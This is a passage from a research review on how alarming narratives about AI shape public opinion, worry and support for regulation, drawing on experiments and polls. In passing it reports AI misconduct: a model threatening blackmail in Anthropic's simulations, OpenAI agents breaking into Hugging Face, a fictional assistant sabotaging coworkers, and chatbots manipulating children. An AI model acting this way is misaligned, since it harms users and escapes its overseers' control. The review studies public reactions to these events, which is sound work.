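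Four of the packets were neutral explanations, two about large language models and two about recommendation systems like the one that suggests films on Netflix. For each subject, one version described the system in human-like terms and the other used plainer language. In one article, the human-like version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while the plainer version states that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them."

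The fifth packet, called Doomsday, went to 97 of the 815. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair.

The human-like wording had little or no effect. The researchers compared the two versions on 13 outcomes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both subjects combined, the evidence favored "no difference" on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For opinions of AI's effect on society, the data were about eight times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it made one.

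The Doomsday packet did change opinions. In the table, a higher score means more agreement with the view in the first column. The first three rows use five-point scales, and the last uses a scale from 0 to 1.

| View | Doomsday readers before | Doomsday readers after | Change | Change in the other four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | 2.25 | 1.85 | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
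| Testing can make AI safe | 2.17 | 1.85 | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 3.21 | 3.07 | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |
| AI will replace human workers | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.01 to +0.02 |

The evidence for the first two changes was strong. A drop of 0.40 is a tenth of the scale's full range, which is noticeable after one reading session but far from a reversal of opinion. Readers were no more likely to expect AI to replace workers, and they didn't blame users or developers any more or less when AI caused harm.

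People who had just read about rogue AI seemed slightly less worried about losing control of it, probably because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. The statements people considered went from mild ones, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, to much stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but it fell least among the Doomsday readers, so the packet may have increased their fear of losing control. This remains a guess because the researchers tested only the change within the Doomsday group, and that result was inconclusive.

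The Doomsday packet also can't show that frightening language changes minds, because it differed from the others in its facts and arguments as well as its tone. Someone who learns that a company's own model resorted to blackmail in a test has a reason to be less confident in AI, even if the report is written calmly. A better test would give two groups the same findings, written in a dry style for one and an alarming style for the other. We also don't know whether the effect lasted, since everyone answered right after reading.

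Even so, the result agrees with the older experiments. Carpenter's label and the menacing pictures made little difference without a supporting argument, but the Pandora's box text and the Doomsday articles gave people something new to consider.

Wording may matter more when it explains something. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of several definitions of AI. The two that worked best helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. Telling people directly what AI does seems more promising than just deleting the word "thinks" from an article. However, only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed.

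### Whether any of this applies to chatbots

The New York experiment comes closest to testing opinions about chatbots. Its packets on language models discuss ChatGPT, and some of its questions concern chatbots, including one that gives a restaurant customer wrong information about allergies. But none of its questions covered companionship, attachment or children. The studies of weapons, care robots and image generators are even less relevant, because an adult's opinion of an armed drone is very weak evidence of whether they would let a daughter confide in Character.AI.

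In the Budapest interviews, a student in 2021 brought up films in which a person and a machine form an emotional bond, but said she couldn't imagine a machine having that effect on her. One student's remark can't show how common that reaction was, but it raises the possibility that people accept that a film like *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, is about something real and still assume that only other people are vulnerable. The surveys of killer robots would miss this.

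Researchers could test the seductive and childlike machines much as Appel and colleagues tested the friendly one. They could randomly assign several hundred parents to watch either *M3GAN* or an equally frightening film about a haunted doll, to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of being scared. Immediately afterward and a month later, they could ask the parents what they think of companion chatbots, homework helpers and AI in general. They should also show the parents sample conversations and ask which ones worry them. Parents who had just watched *M3GAN* might quickly spot a threat of violence but see nothing wrong with a chatbot that thanks a child for keeping a secret.

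## Whether fear of one AI harm reduces concern about others

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about an AI catastrophe makes present harms seem less serious. They found no consistent sign of this among 10,800 people. But they measured survey answers, and many critics who say catastrophe stories distract from present harms were more worried about the effect on newspapers, legislators and foundations.

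### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, filing their predictions before collecting the data.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

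Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. In the second, they judged how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they made all three judgments.

The doom headlines did make catastrophe more believable. On a five-point scale of what AI is capable of, people who read them scored 0.28 points higher than the control group in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. The effects on ratings of present harms were less consistent:

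| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of doom headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
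| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upward.

Six of the seven effects run opposite to the distraction claim, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses statistical significance. Perhaps biased software seemed less important to people who had just read about human extinction. But the fall didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. I would treat it more as a reason for another study than as evidence of distraction.

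The article also reports that people are "much more concerned" about present harms than about catastrophe, which goes a little beyond its three ratings. Participants thought AI more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe and more likely to do so, and they rated the impact of the two about equally. None of the ratings measured worry, and a person can think biased hiring software is very likely without worrying much about it.

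A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true." It adds that Hoes had announced the result by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom," so any bias she had probably favored the distraction claim. That makes the finding more credible, but the post's conclusion is too broad. Hoes's own summary, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, is that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

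The experiments rule out a large, immediate effect from reading a few headlines, but they don't rule out a gradual effect from years of coverage. The control group read nothing, so the experiments also can't show whether doom stories replace other articles that people would have read.

### Worry can hold steady while attention falls

Psychologists call the idea behind the distraction claim the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis. It holds that people have limited emotional resources, so more worry about one threat means less about others. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used the arrival of COVID-19 to test this hypothesis in the United States, Italy and China. They tracked what people said they worried about and paid attention to, along with what appeared in the news and on Twitter. As worry about the virus rose, attention to climate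 change fell, but worry about climate change did not.

A similar split between concern and attention is plausible for AI. Someone may be as troubled by biased software as ever but read nothing about it for a month because every article they see is about rogue agents. The split could be sharper in legislatures and foundations, which have limited time and money.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published five months after the Zurich study, still argues that "outsized attention" to superintelligence undermines the governance of AI systems already in use. A survey of newspaper readers could not disprove this claim, because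 it is about the policy debate. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously.

### What happened to attention and money in 2023

Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance, complained in December 2023 that people on both sides were asserting, without checking, that attention to existential risk did or did not distract from AI's current harms. His Effective Altruism Forum post, *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023), looked at what followed the surge of warnings that spring. He discloses that he is closer to the people who worry about catastrophe.

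Grunewald's best evidence that fear of catastrophic AI does not crowd out concern about other harms came from policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month that talk of hypothetical harms shifts resources and "legislative attention," yet she called the order "quite comprehensive." At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and only one dealt with matters such as democracy and fairness. Grunewald counts this as some evidence of crowding out, but accepts the organizers' explanation that an international summit suits global dangers and that other bodies were already handling the rest.

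Funding had not stopped either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after a grant of $0.57 million over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, $1.10 million over two years, compared with an earlier $1.00 million over three. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, as Grunewald acknowledges, and nobody knows what they would have given without the warnings.

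His search data are harder to interpret. He estimated how interest in 14 topics changed with interest in existential risk, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, he couldn't distinguish the effect from zero. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League rose as interest in existential risk rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. All four effects were modest, and he assumed that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic.

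Bender was a prominent critic of the doom warnings, so people may have looked her up because of the argument over extinction rather than out of new curiosity about biased software. The same goes for the new Twitter followers that she and other critics gained at the time, which Grunewald also counts as a sign that attention had held up. Critics can become better known for calling a subject a distraction without drawing more attention to the subject they would rather discuss.

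Grunewald calls each strand of evidence weak but finds them persuasive together. They make it unlikely that funding and policy for present harms collapsed as soon as extinction was in the news, which is the worst version of the claim. They wouldn't reveal a milder loss, and they end in 2023. He thinks the argument over distraction is itself a distraction, because people who agreed on the size of the risks would have little left to argue about. That seems only partly right, since two legislators who agreed on every probability would still have to decide which bill to take up first.

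### Concerned about everything

Surveys that list AI risks one by one tend to find that most people are concerned about nearly all of them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians’ Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on a representative survey of 1,454 Canadians from late 2025. It asked about young people's use of chatbots, and these shares were somewhat or very concerned:

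- **Misinformation:** 81%
- **Privacy:** 79%
- **Effects on critical thinking:** 79%
- **Mental wellbeing and isolation:** 78%
- **Poorer learning:** 75%
- **Emotional dependence:** 75%
- **Risky behavior, including self-harm:** 73%

The shares add up to 540%, so the average respondent was concerned about more than five of the seven harms. That would be hard to explain if people had a fixed amount of concern to divide among them. People can also worry about catastrophe alongside other harms. Angus Reid's *Motivational Pathways* reports that 95% of Canadians expect AI misinformation to become a major problem for society, and that 86% worry advanced AI could act against human values.

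These numbers are nearly useless for setting priorities. Suppose two people answer "very concerned" to all seven questions. One would spend a regulator's whole budget on privacy and the other would spend it all on preventing self-harm, but their answers are identical. Respondents also give up nothing by saying they are concerned, and someone who had never thought about how chatbots affect critical thinking may feel that "not concerned" would sound careless.

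People seem less concerned about AI when they compare it with other problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that in various polls around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. But when the Seismic Foundation, a group that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as less important than war, climate change or unemployment.

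### Whether predator stories crowd out other chatbot harms

Stories about chatbots that groom children could leave people less worried about privacy, bad advice or adults who become dependent on a companion chatbot, or they could make people warier of AI in general. No experiment appears to have tested which effect they have.

The polls show no sign that fear of one AI harm reduces concern about others. In the Canadian survey, misinformation and privacy ranked slightly ahead of emotional dependence and self-harm as concerns, even though the fieldwork took place only months after the Raine family's lawsuit made headlines. Pew's 2026 survey also found widespread fear among Americans for their personal data. But neither poll shows what people would have answered without the predator stories. The Canadian survey also shows how adults can be overlooked even if concern for them hasn't fallen, since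 its questions covered only young people and couldn't measure worry about adults.

The closest experiments are in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). Some participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person, that deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its coworkers. Others read about an assistant that downloaded ordinary software and harmed no one. People who read about the saboteur thought worse of that assistant and of others of its kind, whether chatbots or humans.

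In a second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants judged AIs or humans in general. One bad AI still lowered their opinion of all AIs, but one bad human no longer lowered their opinion of all humans. A story about "Mafia Husband" might therefore make a parent suspicious of an AI homework helper too.

However, Manoli and colleagues measured a particular kind of suspicion, whether people expected AIs to behave immorally, for example by breaking the law. A chatbot can expose a user's secrets or give wrong medical advice without seeming wicked, so a reader watching for a villain may be no better prepared for either harm. *The As-If Machine* (2026) also cites research in which accounts that dwell too heavily on a single case fail to change attitudes toward the wider system. Readers of a story about one Character.AI victim might therefore delete that app without becoming warier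 of other chatbots.

Search data suggest that fear of one AI harm doesn't necessarily reduce concern about others. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 pause letter, a public statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists, and the British summit, and rose only in late August 2025, with the news about chatbots and suicide. A child's death seems to have prompted people to look for rules on AI in general, which none of the extinction warnings had done. The researchers, who want to mobilize the public, acknowledge that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting engagement. People who searched for "AI regulation" after reading about Adam Raine may also have been thinking only of children's safety.

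### Whether child safety carries other AI concerns with it

Some campaigners hope that pressure over child safety will also reduce frontier risks, the dangers from the most advanced models, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* makes this case. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media compares chatbots to car seats, which must pass tests before going on sale. A government that could require such tests to protect children could also require tests of whether chatbots help people make weapons. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's online safety at the London School of Economics, adds that adults are just as vulnerable to flattery and persuasion, so safer design would protect them too.

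Trippenbach and colleagues make a similar argument about independent audits, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Their model is environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They call this path plausible but do not predict it, and they warn that the pressure could end in age limits or symbolic bans.

Leicht's *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raine lawsuit, argues that public anger creates a rare chance to pass serious AI laws and that narrow fixes would waste it. Children lie their way past age checks or move to less careful products. Once a rule exists, a company can answer every new tragedy by saying that the system worked and that the child or the parents got around it. Leicht expects the anger to fade before anyone has dealt with the larger question of how very persuasive machines should treat the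 people who rely on them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has a milder worry that separate laws for separate risks will add up to a patchwork with gaps.

Whether a rule aimed at one AI harm helps with others depends on the type of rule. Testing whether a chatbot flirts with a 13-year-old does not show whether it can help design a virus. But a regulator with trained auditors, access to unreleased models and the power to delay a launch could use them against both risks, whereas an age check provides none of these. California's experience supports Leicht on this point. The original version of the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have required safety audits of companies' models, according to Transformer, but a weaker version reached the legislature.

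In Washington, child safety has both protected other AI rules and been offered in exchange for them. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a longtime supporter of online safety laws, as the main obstacle to a moratorium on state AI laws. In the open letter *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (Institute for Family Studies, 2025), a coalition of child-safety advocates says it spent six months organizing against the moratorium and a later attempt to override state AI laws. State laws on biased hiring software stood to benefit from that campaign as much as laws on AI companions did.

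In June 2026 the White House tried to use the same pressure for the opposite purpose, negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would pass federal children's safety measures and override state AI rules. Her office said it would not be "blanket preemption." Such a deal might protect children while removing protections for people harmed by other uses of AI. The Zurich experiments could not have detected this kind of competition, because it can happen without voters becoming less worried about anything.

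A later draft did more to address fears of a catastrophe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state AI laws. Pressure over children may have helped produce that blocking power, but so may the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier.

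## Whether frightening stories raise support for regulation

In experiments, frightening articles about AI slightly raise support for regulating it but change people's opinions of AI itself much more. Rules that protect children from chatbots were already so popular before Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI that later stories had little room to raise support. The stories may have had more effect on how much people care about those rules, but most polls don't measure that.

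### Support for rules on minors

In February 2025 Morning Consult polled 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reports that 82% wanted to bar under-16s from chatbots designed for romantic or erotic relationships, and 87% would hold a company accountable if its chatbot encouraged someone to cause harm and the harm occurred. The group released these results on 6 March, about a month before Adam Raine died.

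After the Raine lawsuit made headlines, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, asked 2,000 Americans similar questions. In its *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, about 90% agreed that companies should be prohibited from deploying chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. The same share said families should be able to sue an AI company if its products contributed to harms to their child, such as suicide or sexual exploitation. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the difference between them doesn't measure a change in opinion, but they give no sign that the Raine case united a previously divided public.

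Earlier stories could have contributed to the 82%. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI the previous October, and MacKenzie mentioned her case when announcing the results in *Voters Alarmed by AI Chatbots’ Impacts, Polling Finds*. But many of the voters can't have followed such stories closely. In the same poll, 19% had never heard of ChatGPT, yet only 6% had no opinion on barring under-16s from romantic chatbots, so at least one voter in eight took a position on the rule without having heard of the best-known chatbot. These voters were probably applying a general belief that children should be kept away from erotic products.

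Rules that have nothing to do with children can be just as popular. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of 1,690 adults surveyed supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. Support for regulating AI had also grown before Garcia sued. Public Citizen, a consumer group, lists favorable polls in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026). In one of them, a YouGov survey from September 2024, 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than in a similar survey a year earlier. Predator stories about chatbots can't explain most of that rise, because the most famous ones hadn't yet appeared.

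Support is much lower for a measure that would affect every teenager. *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* (Gottfried and Anderson, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 9,750 adults in which 56% supported the ban, 21% opposed it and 23% weren't sure. Parents of children under 18 were more supportive (65%) than other adults (52%).

| Source | Date of survey | Rule | In favor |
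|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | February 2025 | Bar under-16s from romantic or erotic chatbots | 82% |
| Institute for Family Studies | After the Raine lawsuit | Prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors | About 90% |
| Public Citizen, citing a survey of parents | February 2026 | Alert parents if a child discusses something harmful or illegal with a chatbot | 85% |
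| Gottfried and Anderson | May–June 2026 | Ban under-16s from social media | 56% |
| Verasight | July 2026 | Independent review of the most powerful AI systems | 89% |

Pew asked about a social media ban, so its results can't show how many people would keep teenagers off chatbots altogether. But they show that people who worry about children can still hesitate to support a ban.

### What a 90% question leaves out

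One question in the Institute for Family Studies poll asked whether companies ought to be "PROHIBITED from deploying AI chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors." People could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat. Only three of the 2,000 gave no opinion, while almost a quarter of Pew's respondents chose "not sure" on the social media ban. Disagreeing with the chatbot statement would mean taking a position most people find repugnant. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads them.

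The question doesn't mention what a prohibition would involve. To obey it, a company would need to know which users are minors, so it might have to check every adult's age. It would also have to decide what counts as sexual, and a cautious company might block a 15-year-old's questions about contraception or abuse. A pollster could add, "even if all adults had to show identification before using a chatbot, and chatbots refused some teenagers' questions about sex." Many people would probably still agree, because they think nothing could justify the conversations. Others would not, but both groups would answer the original question the same way.

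The institute did ask one question with a trade-off: whether Congress should give priority to protecting children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide" or to blocking state laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth." Ninety percent chose protecting children. But the question put the whole burden on technology companies and asked respondents to give up nothing themselves. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a similar question from May 2025, in which 86% preferred to focus on protecting children online and 7% preferred to avoid regulation for the sake of growth and innovation.

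Opinion looks less settled when children aren't one of the options. In November 2025, YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies asked about a plan to block state AI laws through a military spending bill. According to Public Citizen's list, 57% opposed the plan, 19% supported it, and about a quarter took neither side. Only 43% of Trump voters opposed it, although 89% of them had put protecting children ahead of blocking state laws. The results suggest that much of the 90% was responding to the mention of children rather than to state regulation in general. Similarly, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's own poll, only 58% of voters were more worried that government would regulate chatbots too little than too much.

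In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries compare pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal combined a main goal (safety or innovation), a regulator (government or companies) and a level (national or international). This design, called a conjoint experiment, varies the combinations at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature adds to a proposal's appeal.

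People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, against 44% for those that put innovation first. This 12-point difference was roughly four times the effect of either of the other two features. The preference is clear but much weaker than the nine-to-one split in the child-safety polls. That comparison is loose, since these proposals concerned work, policing and warfare, and people were judging three features at once.

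In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. If frightening stories make people see AI that way, they could increase support for strict rules. But the study didn't experimentally change how afraid people were, and cautious people may both see more risk in AI and want stricter rules for most things.

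### Why near-unanimity hides a story's effect

When 90% of people already support a rule, a story can add ten points at most. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people and have half of them read about a chatbot that groomed a child. Support for the rule is 92% among the readers and 90% among the rest. The story may have persuaded a fifth of the people who would otherwise have disagreed, which would be a large effect. But with groups of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

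If the same story persuaded a fifth of the people who didn't already support Pew's social media ban, support would rise from 56% to about 65%. An experiment of the same size would easily detect that increase. Researchers who want to know whether predator stories affect policy should therefore ask about rules that people disagree about.

Pew's repeated questions show the same pattern over time. Between 2023 and 2026, support for requiring parental consent for minors' social media accounts rose from 81% to 85%, support for age checks from 71% to 78%, and support for time limits from 69% to 78%. Parental consent, the most popular measure, seems to have gained the least, but it also had the fewest people left to persuade. As a share of the people who didn't support each rule in 2023, the gains are similar, ranging from 21% to 29%.

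Pew asked the same questions in both years, so opinion very probably did change. No one can tell from the figures whether stories about harmed children changed it, because the same three years also included new state laws, bans abroad and many parents' own experience of teenagers with phones.

Researchers could also look at how strongly people agree. In the February 2025 poll, 68% strongly agreed with barring under-16s from romantic chatbots and 14% somewhat agreed. A moving story might turn many of the 14% into strong supporters without changing the 82% total.

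### Experiments with alarming articles

A randomized experiment from May 2024 measured support for regulation directly. Some of the 3,165 American participants read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI, including surveillance, errors and students who never learn to write. Others read a parallel article on the benefits of AI, and a control group read only a short definition of it. The researchers' university paid for the survey.

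Readers of the risk article rated AI's future effects on jobs, health care, education and other parts of life 0.80 points lower than the control group did, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated federal regulation of AI only 0.21 points more important (p = 0.008). The benefits article made people more optimistic about AI but didn't reduce their support for regulation.

The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article, so it may have kept more impatient people than the other groups. But readers of the benefits article went through the same screening and didn't support regulation any more than the control group did, so the screening probably doesn't explain the result.

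In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found much the same with a warning about AI's energy use. Each of their 2,142 American participants read either that AI uses as much electricity as whole countries or that it can save energy, or read nothing.

The warning lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, from an average of 41.65 in the control group. The effect on regulation is less certain than the effect on beliefs. The researchers had predicted an increase, so they tested only for one and got a p-value of 0.027. The more common test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

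The two scales are easier to compare if each change is a share of the scale's full range:

| Text | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Article on the risks of AI | 13% of the scale, toward pessimism | 3.5% of the scale |
| Warning about energy use | 15% of the scale, toward pessimism | 2.7% of the scale |

In both cases, opinions of AI moved about four or five times as far as support for regulation. In the energy experiment, average support could have risen by another 58 points, so the upper limit of the scale can't fully explain the difference. Perhaps some readers accepted that AI does harm but doubted that government could prevent it.

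The energy warning also made people 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general. An alarming text about one harm can evidently lower opinions of AI more widely, which fits the evidence that new worries about AI tend to add to existing ones rather than replace them.

These experiments have the same weakness as New York University's "Doomsday" packet: the alarming texts differed in facts as well as tone. None of the experiments used a story about a chatbot and a child, and participants answered immediately after reading.

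### What campaigners' own tests add

Campaigners have compared many more messages than academics have, but most of their tests don't measure whether a message raises support for regulation. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues worked with the agency Blue State to test 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition. They repeated this 15 times.

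Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Even people without children ranked children second among the themes. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, and people in focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as examples of the worst that could happen.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important. But it can't show that any message works. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages made people more willing to sign a petition or none did, since some message has to come first. To measure an effect, the researchers would have needed a control group that saw no messages.

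Each theme had three messages, so one poor message could also pull down a theme's average. This happened to mental health, where one message read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been around zero, meaning that people picked its other messages as best and worst about equally often. The message was a very short first-person story of what reporters call "AI psychosis," and its failure suggests that a story doesn't persuade people just because it is personal and disturbing.

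Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge the speed of exponential growth, and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI messages. A simpler explanation is that the Raine lawsuit had been in the news two months earlier, whereas nothing comparable had made extinction seem real.

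OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while the research firm Engagious was testing messages on conservative and liberal men and women. In its focus groups, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they hear. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests.

In late July, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the break-in and found that it had a "sizable persuasive effect." Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. They brought up *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*, but contrary to the discredit claim, the films didn't lead them to dismiss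 the danger. This may be partly because the script had already acknowledged that the subject sounded like science fiction.

Fear mattered less for support for policy. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The measures included government tests of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off an AI in a crisis. So the break-in made catastrophe more plausible to people who apparently would have supported the rules anyway. Conservatives were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government would enforce them competently.

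Engagious names neither a client nor the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the break-in may not account for the whole result. It tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, but says that script was full of weak arguments. A fair comparison would need the strongest case against regulation.

Campaigns choose the messages they test, the opposing arguments and which results to publish, and they are most likely to announce findings that support their strategy. Seismic was already arguing for a focus on everyday harms, and its message test supported that focus. Such tests may still be right, since campaigns waste money if they misjudge what persuades people. The academic experiments deserve more weight on whether alarming texts change opinions, while the campaign tests are more useful for choosing what to test next.

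### Searches for "AI regulation"

The main evidence that predator stories create demand for regulation is a rise in Google searches for "AI regulation" in late August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the rise to news about suicides involving chatbots, since searches for "AI suicide" jumped at the same time. The timing matches the Raine lawsuit, but three things make the link less certain.

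First, searches for "AI suicide" also peaked in April 2023, after the death of a Belgian man who had talked to a chatbot, and in October 2024, when Garcia sued over her son's death. The researchers report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero both times, which suggests that such stories don't automatically send people looking for rules.

Second, other AI news in August 2025 may also have prompted searches for "AI regulation". Reuters revealed a Meta guideline that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and politicians were arguing over whether Congress should block state AI laws. The Meta report is also a predator story, so its influence could support the researchers' general idea while meaning that the Raine case had a smaller effect. The argument over state laws could have prompted searches without any frightening story.

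Third, Google Trends doesn't report how many searches people made. It scales every line on a chart to the chart's highest point, so a huge peak in one term can make the others look like zero. A rise from "near zero" could mean a few hundred extra searches or many thousands. Even a real surge wouldn't show what the searchers wanted. Some may have been journalists, students or company lawyers, and some may have opposed regulation.

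Researchers could separate these explanations with daily data. They could check whether searches started rising within hours of the Raine story or earlier, and whether they rose most where local news covered the case heavily.

### One victim or many

Most predator stories are about one child. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar called this approach episodic framing. Thematic framing instead presents an issue through trends, causes and policies. An episodic report on poverty might follow a mother who can't pay her rent, while a thematic one might explain why rents have risen faster than wages. In experiments with American television news, Iyengar found that viewers of episodic reports tended to hold individuals responsible for a problem, while viewers of thematic reports more often blamed society or government. The strength of the effect varied by issue.

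Applied to chatbots, this theory predicts that a story about one boy in his bedroom will lead people to ask why his parents didn't notice, which would disappoint the families who speak out. A report that a fifth of Australian children who use chatbots have encountered potentially harmful behavior should instead lead people to hold the industry responsible.

Unlike Iyengar's example, a chatbot story about a single child usually involves a company, so a viewer looking for someone to blame can choose Character.AI or OpenAI instead of the mother. Polls show that people are willing to blame companies, but the 87% who would hold them accountable and the 90% who favor a right to sue were not given the option of blaming parents. Someone who thinks a company should pay damages may also think the parents should have taken the phone away.

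*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) provides limited evidence on whom people blame for manipulative chatbot behavior. Participants saw several kinds of such behavior and said who was responsible. When the chatbot simulated authority, 22 named the company, eight the model and two the user. When its reasoning was opaque, 13 named the model, 11 the company and two the user. Few people blamed the user in either scenario, but the party they blamed most often changed. However, the scenarios didn't involve a child's death or a parent who could be blamed.

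Readers who blame one company may also want a narrower remedy than regulation. A reader who concludes that Character.AI was reckless may want it to compensate the family but see no need for a rule that covers its competitors.

The experiments in *The As-If Machine* show how a personal story can make a danger feel close without changing views on policy. They tested an AI system that helped people write a story about their own lives under some future event. In the first experiment, with 1,007 Americans, the event was having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the second, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated.

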